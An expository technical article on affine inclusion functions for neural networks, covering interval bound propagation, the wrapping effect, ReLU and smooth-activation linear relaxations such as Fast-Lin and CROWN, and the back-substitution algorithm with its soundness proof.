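# Affine inclusion functions for neural networks: linear upper and lower bounds that depend on the input interval

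## Intervals, inclusion functions and three measures of tightness

An affine inclusion function for a neural network takes a range of inputs and returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output. The bounds come from two affine functions (weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant), one that stays below the output over the whole range and one that stays above it. Engineers use such bounds to prove that an image classifier gives the same label when an image changes slightly, or that a vehicle steered by a network stays out of an unsafe region. The subject combines interval analysis, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and the formal verification of neural networks.

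Intervals are needed because a network in use rarely receives exact inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of forty-five small networks, each of which turns a distance, two angles and two speeds into scores for five possible advisories. An intruding aircraft may fly at any speed between, say, 0 and 500 mph, and testing a million sample speeds proves nothing about the speeds in between. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, therefore fed whole ranges of inputs through these networks and computed ranges of outputs. If the computed range contains no dangerous output, then no input in the given range can produce one. If it does contain one, the danger may be real or the bounds may just be loose, which is why their tightness matters.

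### Boxes and networks

A box is the set of inputs whose every coordinate lies between a given lower and a given upper value:

$$[\underline{x},\overline{x}]=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^n:\ \underline{x}_i\le x_i\le\overline{x}_i\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

With one input, a box is an ordinary interval. The width of a box is the largest of the differences $\overline{x}_i-\underline{x}_i$, so a box of width zero is a single point.

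A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output on to the next. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a matrix of weights $W$, a vector of biases $b$ and an activation function $\sigma$. Starting from $a^{(0)}=x$, layer $k$ computes

$$z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}a^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\qquad a^{(k)}=\sigma(z^{(k)}),$$

and the last layer usually omits the activation, so that the output is $f(x)=W^{(L)}a^{(L-1)}+b^{(L)}$. The numbers in $z^{(k)}$ are the pre-activations, one per neuron. The commonest activation is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero; the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are smooth. As a small example Bollig gives a network with three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers,

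$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, and the first adds whatever $x_1$ has over it.

### Inclusion functions and their properties

An inclusion function $F$ assigns to every input box an output box that contains every value of $f$ on it. In the notation of Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, it consists of a lower and an upper part with

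$$\underline{F}(\underline{x},\overline{x})\le f(z)\le\overline{F}(\underline{x},\overline{x})\quad\text{for every } z\in[\underline{x},\overline{x}].$$

This requires only safety, so an inclusion function can be valid but useless. One example for the hyperbolic tangent is the rule that returns $[-1,1]$ for every interval.

The standard construction splits $f$ into elementary operations, replaces each with its own best interval version and composes them. The resulting natural inclusion function (or natural interval extension) depends on how $f$ is written. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, show this with $(x+1)^2$ on $[-1,1]$. The factored form gives $[0,2]^2=[0,4]$, which is the true range. The expanded form $x^2+2x+1$ gives $[0,1]+[-2,2]+1=[-1,4]$. The lower bound $-1$ combines $x^2=0$, which needs $x=0$, with $2x=-2$, which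 needs $x=-1$. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as separate variables, which is known as the dependency problem.

An inclusion function is minimal if it always returns the smallest box that contains the true range, as the factored form above does. (Harapanahalli and colleagues call this "tight".) It is thin if it is exact at single points. Even the expanded form is thin, and at $x=1$, for example, it gives $1+2+1=4$. On a computer, thinness holds only up to rounding, because a careful program, such as that of Wang and colleagues, rounds every bound outward.

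An inclusion function is monotone if its output on a box contains its output on every smaller box inside it. The expanded form gives $[1,4]$ on $[0,1]$, which lies inside its output $[-1,4]$ on $[-1,1]$. Monotonicity can fail when a rule uses different methods for different boxes. If a program used the factored form on $[-1,1]$ but the expanded form on anything narrower, then shrinking the input to $[-1,0.9]$ would move the lower bound from 0 down to $-1$. Layer-by-layer interval evaluation of a network is monotone if the interval version of the activation is monotone; *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) contains a proof. Wang and colleagues derive safety from thinness and monotonicity. By thinness, $f(x)=F([x,x])$, and by monotonicity, $F([x,x])$ lies inside $F(X)$ for every box $X$ that contains $x$.

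A localized inclusion function, finally, has coefficients computed once on an outer box and is valid for every box inside it. Affine bounds are the main case. Suppose that

$$\underline{C}x+\underline{d}\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ \overline{C}x+\overline{d}$$

on the outer box. For any inner box $[\underline{x},\overline{x}]$ one then gets an output interval by putting each coordinate at whichever end is worse:

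$$\underline{F}=\underline{C}^{+}\underline{x}+\underline{C}^{-}\overline{x}+\underline{d},\qquad \overline{F}=\overline{C}^{+}\overline{x}+\overline{C}^{-}\underline{x}+\overline{d},$$

where $C^{+}$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $C^{-}$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. On $[-1,1]$ the term $x^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $1+2x\le(x+1)^2\le2+2x$. For the inner box $[0,0.5]$ these lines give $[1,3]$, against a true range of $[1,2.25]$. At the single point $x=0$ they give $[1,2]$, although the function's value there is 1, so this localized inclusion function is not thin. Jafarpour and colleagues obtain an ordinary inclusion function by computing fresh coefficients for each box that comes along, and it is for this version that one can hope for exactness at a point.

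### How the error builds up in a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the natural inclusion function of a network, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. For Bollig's network for the maximum, IBP on the unit square gives $[0,2]$ instead of $[0,1]$. Wang and colleagues give a more informative example, a toy steering network with a distance $x\in[4,6]$ and an approach angle $y\in[1,5]$ as inputs. Its two hidden neurons compute $2x+3y$ and $x+y$, both always positive here, and the output is their difference. IBP gives $[11,27]-[5,11]=[0,22]$. The output 22 would require $x=6$, $y=5$ at the first neuron and $x=4$, $y=1$ at the second. Subtracting the formulas instead of the intervals gives $x+2y$, with range $[6,16]$. If a safety rule caps the output, a steering angle, at 20, this range proves that the network complies, but IBP's range does not. Cutting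 the angle's interval in half and bounding each half separately tightens IBP's range to $[2,20]$, which is just enough to prove compliance.

Geometrically, the pairs of values that the two hidden neurons can take together fill a slanted parallelogram, and IBP replaces it with the upright rectangle around it, including corners that no input reaches. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the extra points as combinations of neuron values that are individually feasible but not jointly realizable. The error compounds when this replacement is repeated at every step, which is called the wrapping effect.

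The classical example, due to the interval-analysis pioneer Ramon Moore, is a rotating square. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works it through for a square with sides of 0.1. Each step turns the current square by 45 degrees and replaces it with the smallest upright square that contains it, which multiplies the side length by $\sqrt2$. After eight steps, or one full revolution, the computed sides have grown by a factor of $(\sqrt2)^8=16$ to 1.6, while the true square is back in its original position with sides of 0.1.

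Linear layers can rotate their inputs too. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that layer-by-layer boxes grow exponentially even when every layer is a linear map that preserves all distances. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives the exact loss for purely linear networks. The best possible box comes from multiplying the weight matrices first and taking absolute values afterwards, so that terms of opposite sign can cancel, while IBP takes absolute values at each layer. For example, two 45-degree rotations make a 90-degree one, which leaves the size of a box unchanged, but the product of their absolute values doubles it. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that when a fixed matrix $A$ is applied repeatedly, the intervals can diverge even though the true sequence converges, because the intervals depend on the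 largest eigenvalue of $|A|$ and not on the eigenvalues of $A$.

### The best possible box, and why nobody computes it

The minimal inclusion function has a simple formula. For each output coordinate $i$,

$$\underline{F}_i^{\min}(\underline{x},\overline{x})=\min_{z\in[\underline{x},\overline{x}]}f_i(z),\qquad \overline{F}_i^{\min}(\underline{x},\overline{x})=\max_{z\in[\underline{x},\overline{x}]}f_i(z).$$

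Its width is easy to control. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the smallest number with $\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\infty\le L\|x-y\|_\infty$ for all $x$ and $y$, where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. Jafarpour and colleagues show that the minimal output box is at most $L$ times as wide as the input box. Pick the output coordinate $i$ with the widest interval. A network is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, so $f_i$ attains its maximum at some point $\eta$ of the box and its minimum at some point $\xi$. Then

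$$\overline{F}_i^{\min}-\underline{F}_i^{\min}=f_i(\eta)-f_i(\xi)\le\|f(\eta)-f(\xi)\|_\infty\le L\,\|\eta-\xi\|_\infty\le L\,\|\overline{x}-\underline{x}\|_\infty .$$

The proof only compares points in the box, so $L$ can be the Lipschitz constant on the box alone. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) prove this version in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*. Even this bound can be loose. For example, $(x+1)^2$ has slope at most 4 on $[-1,1]$, so the bound allows a width of 8, but the true width is 4.

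The minimum and the maximum are hard to compute. A method that computed them quickly for every ReLU network could also solve hard combinatorial problems quickly, and a construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows why. Each node $i$ of a graph gets an input $x_i\in[0,1]$, and the network sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)=|x_i-x_j|$ over all edges. The sum is convex in each coordinate, so each coordinate can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the sum, and some corner of the unit box therefore attains the maximum. A corner splits the nodes into those with value 0 and those with value 1, and the sum counts the edges between the two groups. The upper end of the minimal inclusion function is therefore the answer to Max-Cut, a standard NP-hard problem, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

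Exact verification can remain hard even when the network is restricted. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for ReLU networks with one input in $[0,1]$ and layers at most four neurons wide, deciding whether the output stays within $\pm\tfrac18$ is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows, on the usual assumption that satisfiability problems need exponential time, that the exponent in the running time must grow with the input dimension and the number of layers. The hardness also doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian adds small Gaussian noise to every weight and bias and finds that no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on all such networks, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for every problem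 in NP.

These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and exact verifiers settle many practical instances. But a method that must return bounds for any network in predictable time has to allow some looseness.

### Gap, output width and excess width

Three different numbers measure that looseness, and discussions of "tight bounds" often slide from one to another.

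The pointwise gap is the difference between the upper and the lower affine bound at one input $x$, namely $(\overline{C}x+\overline{d})-(\underline{C}x+\underline{d})$. The output width is $\overline{F}-\underline{F}$, the width of the interval that remains once $x$ has ranged over the box. The excess width is the output width minus the width of the true range, and it alone measures the overestimation of the range. In the steering example IBP has an output width of 22 and an excess width of 12, since the true range already takes up 10. Jafarpour and colleagues define their rate of convergence through this last quantity. (With several outputs, they subtract the largest true width from the largest computed one.)

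On $[-r,r]$ the term $x^2$ lies between 0 and $r^2$, so the lines $1+2x$ and $1+2x+r^2$ enclose $(x+1)^2$. The table compares them with the minimal interval, which gives a pair of constant bounds.

| Input box | Bounds | Pointwise gap | Output width | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | affine | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| $[-1,1]$ | minimal interval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $[-0.1,0.1]$ | affine | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
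| $[-0.1,0.1]$ | minimal interval | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $[-0.01,0.01]$ | affine | 0.0001 | 0.0401 | 0.0001 |
| $[-0.01,0.01]$ | minimal interval | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The minimal interval has no excess width, but on the middle box its gap is forty times that of the affine bounds, so a small excess width does not imply a small gap. The converse holds because the upper end of the output interval can exceed the true maximum by at most the largest gap on the box, and the lower end can fall below the true minimum by at most the same amount. The excess width is therefore at most twice the largest gap.

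The output width behaves differently from the other two measures because it cannot fall below the width of the true range. Where $f$ has a nonzero slope, its range on a narrow box is roughly the slope times the box width (in the table, $2\times 2r=4r$). The output width therefore normally shrinks no faster than linearly, however good the method. The exceptions are places where the function is flat, such as a region in which every ReLU of the last hidden layer outputs zero, or the bottom of the parabola at $x=-1$.

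The most relevant measure depends on how the bounds are used. Checking that the steering angle stays below 20 requires only the upper end of the output interval, and the excess width is the amount by which a better method could still narrow that interval. The gap matters more when analyzing a feedback loop, where the network's output affects the state it takes as input, because that analysis can use the two affine functions directly. In the table, the gap falls a hundredfold when the box becomes ten times narrower, but this depends on the square function being smooth. For a single ReLU whose kink stays in the middle of the box, the largest gap falls only tenfold.

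## Enclosing one neuron between two lines

A feedforward network is affine everywhere except at its activation functions, so affine bounds for the whole network start from affine bounds for single neurons. Suppose that the bounds on the earlier layers confine a neuron's pre-activation $z$ to an interval $[l,u]$. A linear relaxation of the activation function $\sigma$ on this interval is a pair of lines with

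$$\underline{a}z+\underline{b}\ \le\ \sigma(z)\ \le\ \overline{a}z+\overline{b}\quad\text{for every } z\in[l,u].$$

The lines may cross the graph of $\sigma$ outside $[l,u]$, because the neuron's input never leaves that interval. A narrower interval therefore allows tighter lines. How much tighter they can be depends on whether the graph has a kink inside the interval.

### ReLU: off, on or unstable

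*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts ReLU neurons into three groups. If $u\le0$, the neuron always outputs zero, and both lines can be the constant 0. If $l\ge0$, the neuron passes $z$ on unchanged, and both lines can be $z$. In these two cases ReLU is a straight line on the interval, so the gap between the lines is zero however wide the interval is. Only neurons in the third group, the unstable neurons with $l<0<u$, add error.

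For an unstable neuron the upper line is easy to find. ReLU is convex, which means that a straight segment between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The chord from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$ is therefore a valid upper line:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

No other valid upper line is lower than the chord at any point of the interval. Any valid upper line must have height at least 0 at the left endpoint $l$ and at least $u$ at the right endpoint $u$, so it lies on or above the chord at both endpoints and therefore between them.

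The lower line can be $az$ for any $0\le a\le1$, since $az\le z$ for positive $z$ and $az\le0$ for negative $z$. Any other valid line is at or below one of these across the whole interval, so it can be ignored. A line steeper than 1 that fits under ReLU is at most $u$ at the right end and falls faster than $z$ to the left, so it is never above the line $z$. By the mirror-image argument, a line with negative slope is never above the constant 0. A line with slope between 0 and 1 that misses the kink can be raised until it touches the kink. No single $a$ is best everywhere, because a larger $a$ brings the line closer to ReLU for positive $z$ but takes it further away for negative $z$.

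### Choosing the lower slope

The gap between the chord and $az$ is affine in $z$, so it is largest at one end of the interval. It equals $-al$ at the left end and $(1-a)u$ at the right end.

Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the chord by setting $a=u/(u-l)$. The gap is then the same at every $z$:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)-\frac{u}{u-l}z=\frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

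Since $(u+l)^2\ge0$, we have $-4ul\le(u-l)^2$, so the gap is at most $(u-l)/4$, a quarter of the interval's width. It reaches this bound when the kink is at the midpoint of the interval.

Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, since the upper and lower bounds can then share their coefficients. This choice also makes the largest gap between the lines across a kink as small as possible. At $z=0$, every valid upper line has at least the chord's height, $-ul/(u-l)$, and every valid lower line has at most height 0. Any pair of lines therefore has a gap of at least $-ul/(u-l)$ at the kink, and the parallel pair has no larger gap anywhere.

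CROWN, the successor to Fast-Lin, uses a different criterion. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, minimise the area between the lower line and ReLU. This area consists of two triangles, one on each side of the kink:

$$\tfrac12\,a\,l^2+\tfrac12\,(1-a)\,u^2.$$

The expression is linear in $a$, so an extreme value of $a$ always minimises it. CROWN sets $a=1$ if $u\ge-l$ and $a=0$ otherwise. The largest vertical gap is then the smaller of $u$ and $-l$. This is at least as large as the gap between the parallel lines, and twice as large when the kink is in the middle of the interval.

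The interval $[-1,3]$ shows how the criteria conflict. The chord is $\tfrac34(z+1)$, and the true range of the neuron's output is $[0,3]$.

| Lower line | Gap at $z=-1$ | Gap at $z=0$ | Gap at $z=3$ | Area between the lines | Computed output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac34z$ (Fast-Lin) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | $[-0.75,3]$ |
| $z$ (CROWN) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | $[-1,3]$ |
| $0$ | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 6 | $[0,3]$ |

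CROWN's line has the smallest area but gives the worst lower end of the output range. The constant 0 has by far the largest area, but it is the only one of the three that preserves the fact that ReLU is never negative. The best line depends on which values of $z$ matter in the worst case for the whole network, and a rule applied to one neuron at a time lacks that information.

CROWN's rule did better in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin on image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, measuring the size of the perturbation each algorithm could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images. CROWN's average was 19 to 21 percent larger on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26 percent larger on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs. CROWN took roughly twice as long to run. These are averages, though, and Fast-Lin's looser-looking lines are not always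 worse. They touch the graph of ReLU at $l$, at 0 and at $u$, so the bound is exact if the worst case of the relaxed problem puts every neuron at one of these points. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, construct a small two-input network with unstable neurons for which Fast-Lin's bound is exact at every sample of one of the two classes.

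Instead of choosing one lower line, one could keep both extremes, 0 and $z$, together with the chord. The three lines bound a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU on $[l,u]$. However, the bounds then no longer have a closed formula, and a linear programming solver (a numerical optimiser for linear constraints) has to compute them for each neuron. Zhu and colleagues cite a measurement by Fast-Lin's developers in which this approach took 34 to 1,523 times as long as Fast-Lin. They also cite an experiment in which the solvers used 10,000 processor cores for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

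With a single line on each side, the solver is unnecessary. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proves that CROWN's closed formula gives the optimum of the corresponding linear program when both use the same lines, so only different lines can tighten the bounds. The paper therefore drops the fixed rule for choosing lines. It lets each neuron in a later layer use its own set of lines for the earlier layers, and searches for the set that gives that neuron the tightest bounds. For ReLU, this makes the slope $a$ a free parameter. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can stop adjusting the slopes at any time.

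### Chords and tangents for smooth functions

Smooth activations can be bounded in the same way. Where the function is convex, a chord lies above it and every tangent lies below; where it is concave, the order is reversed. The hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid and the arctangent are convex for negative $z$ and concave for positive $z$. On $[1,3]$, for example, CROWN therefore uses the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper one.

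The tangent may touch the graph at any point of the interval. A convenient choice is the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord, which exists by the mean value theorem. To see how far apart these two lines are, take a convex function $\sigma$ on $[l,u]$, write $c(z)$ for its chord, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the second derivative $\sigma''$ on the interval. Consider

$$h(z)=c(z)-\sigma(z)-\tfrac{M}{2}(z-l)(u-z).$$

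The chord has no second derivative and the last term contributes $+M$, so $h''=M-\sigma''\ge0$ and $h$ is convex. It is zero at both ends of the interval, and a convex function that is zero at both ends is nowhere positive in between. Hence

$$c(z)-\sigma(z)\ \le\ \tfrac{M}{2}(z-l)(u-z)\ \le\ \tfrac{M}{8}(u-l)^2,$$

where the last step holds because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. At the tangent point the distance between the two parallel lines is exactly $c(z)-\sigma(z)$, so the gap is at most $M(u-l)^2/8$ everywhere. For a concave piece one applies the argument to $-\sigma$. For the square function $M=2$, and on $[-r,r]$ the formula gives $r^2$, the gap between the affine bounds for $(x+1)^2$ on the same interval.

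A tangent at another point leaves a larger maximum gap to the chord, but the gap still shrinks quadratically with the interval's width. In the worst case, the tangent touches the function at one end of the interval, and its distance to the chord at the other end is at most $M(u-l)^2/2$, four times the bound for the parallel tangent.

### When the interval contains an inflection point

An S-shaped function on an interval around zero is neither convex nor concave, and its chord may cut through the graph. CROWN's upper line in this case starts at the left endpoint $(l,\sigma(l))$ and touches the graph at a point $d\ge0$ on the concave side. The point $d$ has to satisfy

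$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d),$$

which a program solves by repeated halving. The line is valid on the concave side because it is a tangent there. On the convex side it meets the graph at $l$ and lies above it at 0, so it also lies above the chord between those two points, and this chord lies above the graph. The lower line is the mirror image: it passes through the right endpoint and touches the graph at some $d\le0$.

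Sometimes the point of contact falls outside the interval. On $[-0.1,2]$, for example, the lower line for the hyperbolic tangent would have to touch the graph near $z=-0.77$. CROWN then uses the chord instead, which is a valid lower bound here because the function is concave on almost all of the interval.

On $[-1,1]$ the construction gives the lines $0.816z\pm0.055$ for the hyperbolic tangent, with a gap of about 0.109. On $[-0.5,0.5]$ the gap is about 0.018. Halving the interval divides the gap by almost six, rather than the four expected from the quadratic formula, because the curvature is zero at the inflection point and small near it. Intervals not centred there lack this extra reduction, but the gap still shrinks at least quadratically. This is because each line has a slope that $\sigma$ attains somewhere in the interval, and the slopes of $\sigma$ within the interval differ by at most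 $M(u-l)$. Since each line meets the graph at an endpoint, its vertical distance from the graph is at most $M(u-l)^2$ throughout the interval.

A simpler method, which needs no point of contact, shifts one copy of the chord up until it lies above the graph and another down until it lies below. The argument with $h$ bounds the distance between graph and chord in either direction, so the gap between the two lines is at most $M(u-l)^2/4$ for any twice-differentiable function. For the hyperbolic tangent on $[-1,1]$, the gap is 0.163, which is 1.5 times CROWN's.

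Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use such shifted chords for networks with polynomial activations. They write each polynomial in terms of Bernstein coefficients, a finite list of numbers whose minimum and maximum enclose the polynomial's values on the interval. Subtracting the chord's slope from the coefficients and taking the smallest and largest result gives the two shifts without any search. For a polynomial of degree $n$ they prove a gap of at most

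$$\frac{n}{4(n-1)}\,\Gamma_2\,(u-l)^2,$$

where $\Gamma_2$ bounds the Bernstein coefficients of the second derivative. The leading factor is $\tfrac12$ for degree 2 and approaches $\tfrac14$ for high degrees. Albool and Shoukry use the quadratic rate to decide which neuron's interval to split: halving the interval removes about three quarters of the neuron's gap. When $l=u$ the chord has no slope, and their program uses the derivative of the activation instead.

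### Linear across a kink, quadratic elsewhere

Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smoothed version of ReLU. It is convex, and its second derivative has a maximum of $M=\tfrac14$ at $z=0$. On $[-1,1]$ its endpoint values are about 0.313 and 1.313, so the chord has slope $\tfrac12$ and height 0.813 at $z=0$. The parallel tangent touches the graph at $z=0$, at height $\ln2\approx0.693$. The gap is 0.120, just under the bound $M(u-l)^2/8=0.125$. On $[-0.5,0.5]$ the chord has height 0.724 at $z=0$ and the gap is 0.031.

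On an interval of width $w$ centred at zero, the gap between the parallel lines is $\ln\cosh(w/4)$ for softplus and $w/4$ for ReLU.

| Width of $[l,u]$, centred at 0 | Gap for ReLU | Gap for softplus | $M(u-l)^2/8$ for softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.31 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 |

From width 1 to width 0.1, the gap for ReLU falls tenfold and the gap for softplus a hundredfold. On the wide interval in the first row, softplus is hardly distinguishable from ReLU, and the quadratic formula overestimates its gap almost threefold. Smoothness helps only when the interval is narrow compared with the bend in the graph. A sharper version of softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its largest second derivative is $\beta/4$. With $\beta=100$, even an interval of width 0.1 leaves a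 gap of 0.018, not much smaller than ReLU's 0.025.

ReLU has the advantage over softplus away from the kink. If the interval is centred at $z=0.3$, the ReLU neuron is stable once the width is 0.6 or less, and its gap is then exactly zero. Softplus is curved everywhere, so its gap is positive on every interval of positive width. For a single neuron, the gap therefore shrinks in proportion to the width if a ReLU kink stays at the same relative position inside the interval, shrinks in proportion to the square of the width (or faster) if the activation is smooth, and is zero if a ReLU neuron is stable.

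### What verifiers use now

The best tools still use the two-line relaxation of Fast-Lin and the original CROWN, both from 2018, but they have modified the slope rules. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN as the method underlying many state-of-the-art verifiers. For ReLU, the main change is the free slope of the lower line. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) applies one such verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, to a network that predicts whether a power grid will remain stable. The $\alpha$ stands for the adjustable lower slopes, and the $\beta$ for parameters used when the verifier splits an unstable neuron into its "on" and "off" cases, each of which has a gap of zero. Later versions also handle smooth activations and other nonlinear functions.

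Finding the lines for a smooth activation requires a search. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, CROWN took 16 to 40 percent longer on networks with smooth activations than on ReLU networks of the same size. Checking given lines takes much less computation, and Zhong and colleagues use this in PANDA, a system that lets a company prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights. The company searches for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent lines outside the cryptographic proof, so the proof only needs to include checks of four inequalities at individual points for each relaxation. For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, PANDA produces a proof in about five minutes, and a third party can verify it in ten seconds.

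## From single neurons to the whole network

Two lines bound a neuron's output in terms of its own pre-activation, but a robustness proof needs bounds in terms of the network's input. Back-substitution produces these by starting at the output and replacing each layer with its linear relaxation until the bounds depend only on the input. The lines for a neuron depend on its pre-activation interval, which depends on every layer before it. CROWN therefore bounds the layers from first to last, making a separate backward pass to the input for each one.

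### The algorithm

Let the vectors $\underline{s}^{(\ell)}$ and $\overline{s}^{(\ell)}$ hold the slopes of the lower and upper lines in layer $\ell$, with one entry per neuron, and let $\underline{t}^{(\ell)}$ and $\overline{t}^{(\ell)}$ hold their intercepts. Suppose that layers 1 to $k-1$ already have intervals and lines. In the presentation of Zhong and colleagues, the upper bound on $z^{(k)}$ consists of a matrix $A$ and a vector $d$, which the algorithm updates as it moves back through the network:

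1. Since $z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}a^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$, start with $A=W^{(k)}$ and $d=b^{(k)}$, and set $\ell=k-1$.
2. Replace the activations $a^{(\ell)}$ by lines in $z^{(\ell)}$. A positive entry of $A$ takes the neuron's upper line and a negative entry takes its lower line:
$$d\leftarrow d+A^{+}\overline{t}^{(\ell)}+A^{-}\underline{t}^{(\ell)},\qquad A\leftarrow A^{+}\,\mathrm{diag}(\overline{s}^{(\ell)})+A^{-}\,\mathrm{diag}(\underline{s}^{(\ell)}).$$
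3. Replace $z^{(\ell)}$ by $W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}$:
$$d\leftarrow d+Ab^{(\ell)},\qquad A\leftarrow AW^{(\ell)}.$$
4. Lower $\ell$ by one and repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\ell=0$. Since $a^{(0)}=x$, the result is $z^{(k)}\le Ax+d$.

The lower bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged. The sign rule is needed because a neuron with weight $-2$ makes the sum largest when its output is smallest, so an upper bound on the sum requires a lower bound on that neuron.

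The two affine bounds on $z^{(k)}$ give each neuron in layer $k$ an interval, the interval determines the neuron's lines, and the algorithm moves on to layer $k+1$. The first layer needs no lines before it, because $z^{(1)}=W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}$ is already affine in the input. The last layer yields the bounds for the whole network,

$$\underline{C}x+\underline{d}\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ \overline{C}x+\overline{d}.$$

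All four coefficients depend on the input box, because the box determines the intervals, which determine the lines. Jafarpour and colleagues write each coefficient as a function of the box's two end points.

As before, putting each coordinate at its worse end turns the affine maps into an output interval. On a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, this gives

$$\underline{F}=\underline{C}x_0-\varepsilon|\underline{C}|\mathbf{1}+\underline{d},\qquad \overline{F}=\overline{C}x_0+\varepsilon|\overline{C}|\mathbf{1}+\overline{d},$$

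where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so that $|\overline{C}|\mathbf{1}$ adds up the absolute values in each row. Different outputs may have different worst corners. For a Euclidean ball instead of a box, the length of the row takes the place of the sum of its absolute values.

The input set can also be discrete. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) bounds a language model's output when an attacker may replace up to $\delta$ words of a sentence with synonyms. An affine bound is a sum with one term per word, so the worst replacements are easy to find by going through the sentence from left to right and storing the lowest total so far for each number of replacements.

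Several research groups arrived at this recursion independently. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places the groups' methods in a common framework. DeepZ and Neurify use parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does, while DeepPoly allows different slopes, as CROWN does. With parallel lines, the sign of an entry no longer affects the update of $A$, so the upper and lower maps differ only by a constant.

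### Why the bounds hold

The proof uses induction over the layers to show that, for every $x$ in the box, each pre-activation lies in the interval the algorithm computes for it. A second induction, inside the first, handles the backward pass. In the first layer, the pre-activations are affine functions of $x$, so the worst-corner formula gives their exact minimum and maximum.

Now assume the claim for layers 1 to $k-1$. For every $x$ in the box, each neuron in these layers receives a pre-activation from the interval on which its lines are valid. The lines therefore enclose its output. It remains to show that the backward pass preserves the inequality

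$$z^{(k)}\le Aa^{(\ell)}+d\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box}.$$

At the start it holds with equality. Suppose it holds for some $\ell\ge1$, and consider the entry $A_{ij}$ that multiplies the output of neuron $j$. If $A_{ij}\ge0$, the upper line gives

$$A_{ij}a_j^{(\ell)}\le A_{ij}\bigl(\overline{s}_j^{(\ell)}z_j^{(\ell)}+\overline{t}_j^{(\ell)}\bigr).$$

If $A_{ij}<0$, multiplying the lower line's inequality by $A_{ij}$ reverses it, so

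$$A_{ij}a_j^{(\ell)}\le A_{ij}\bigl(\underline{s}_j^{(\ell)}z_j^{(\ell)}+\underline{t}_j^{(\ell)}\bigr).$$

Adding these inequalities over all $j$ gives exactly the update in step 2. Step 3 only replaces $z^{(\ell)}$ by an expression equal to it, so the inequality now holds for $\ell-1$. At $\ell=0$ it becomes $z^{(k)}\le Ax+d$, and the largest value of the right-hand side on the box is a valid upper end for the interval. The lower end follows in the same way, which completes the induction. $\square$

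The argument requires the earlier intervals to be valid, however they were computed. A fast, crude method can therefore supply the intervals for the hidden layers, which may make the final bounds looser but not wrong. Most of the faster variants of CROWN rely on this.

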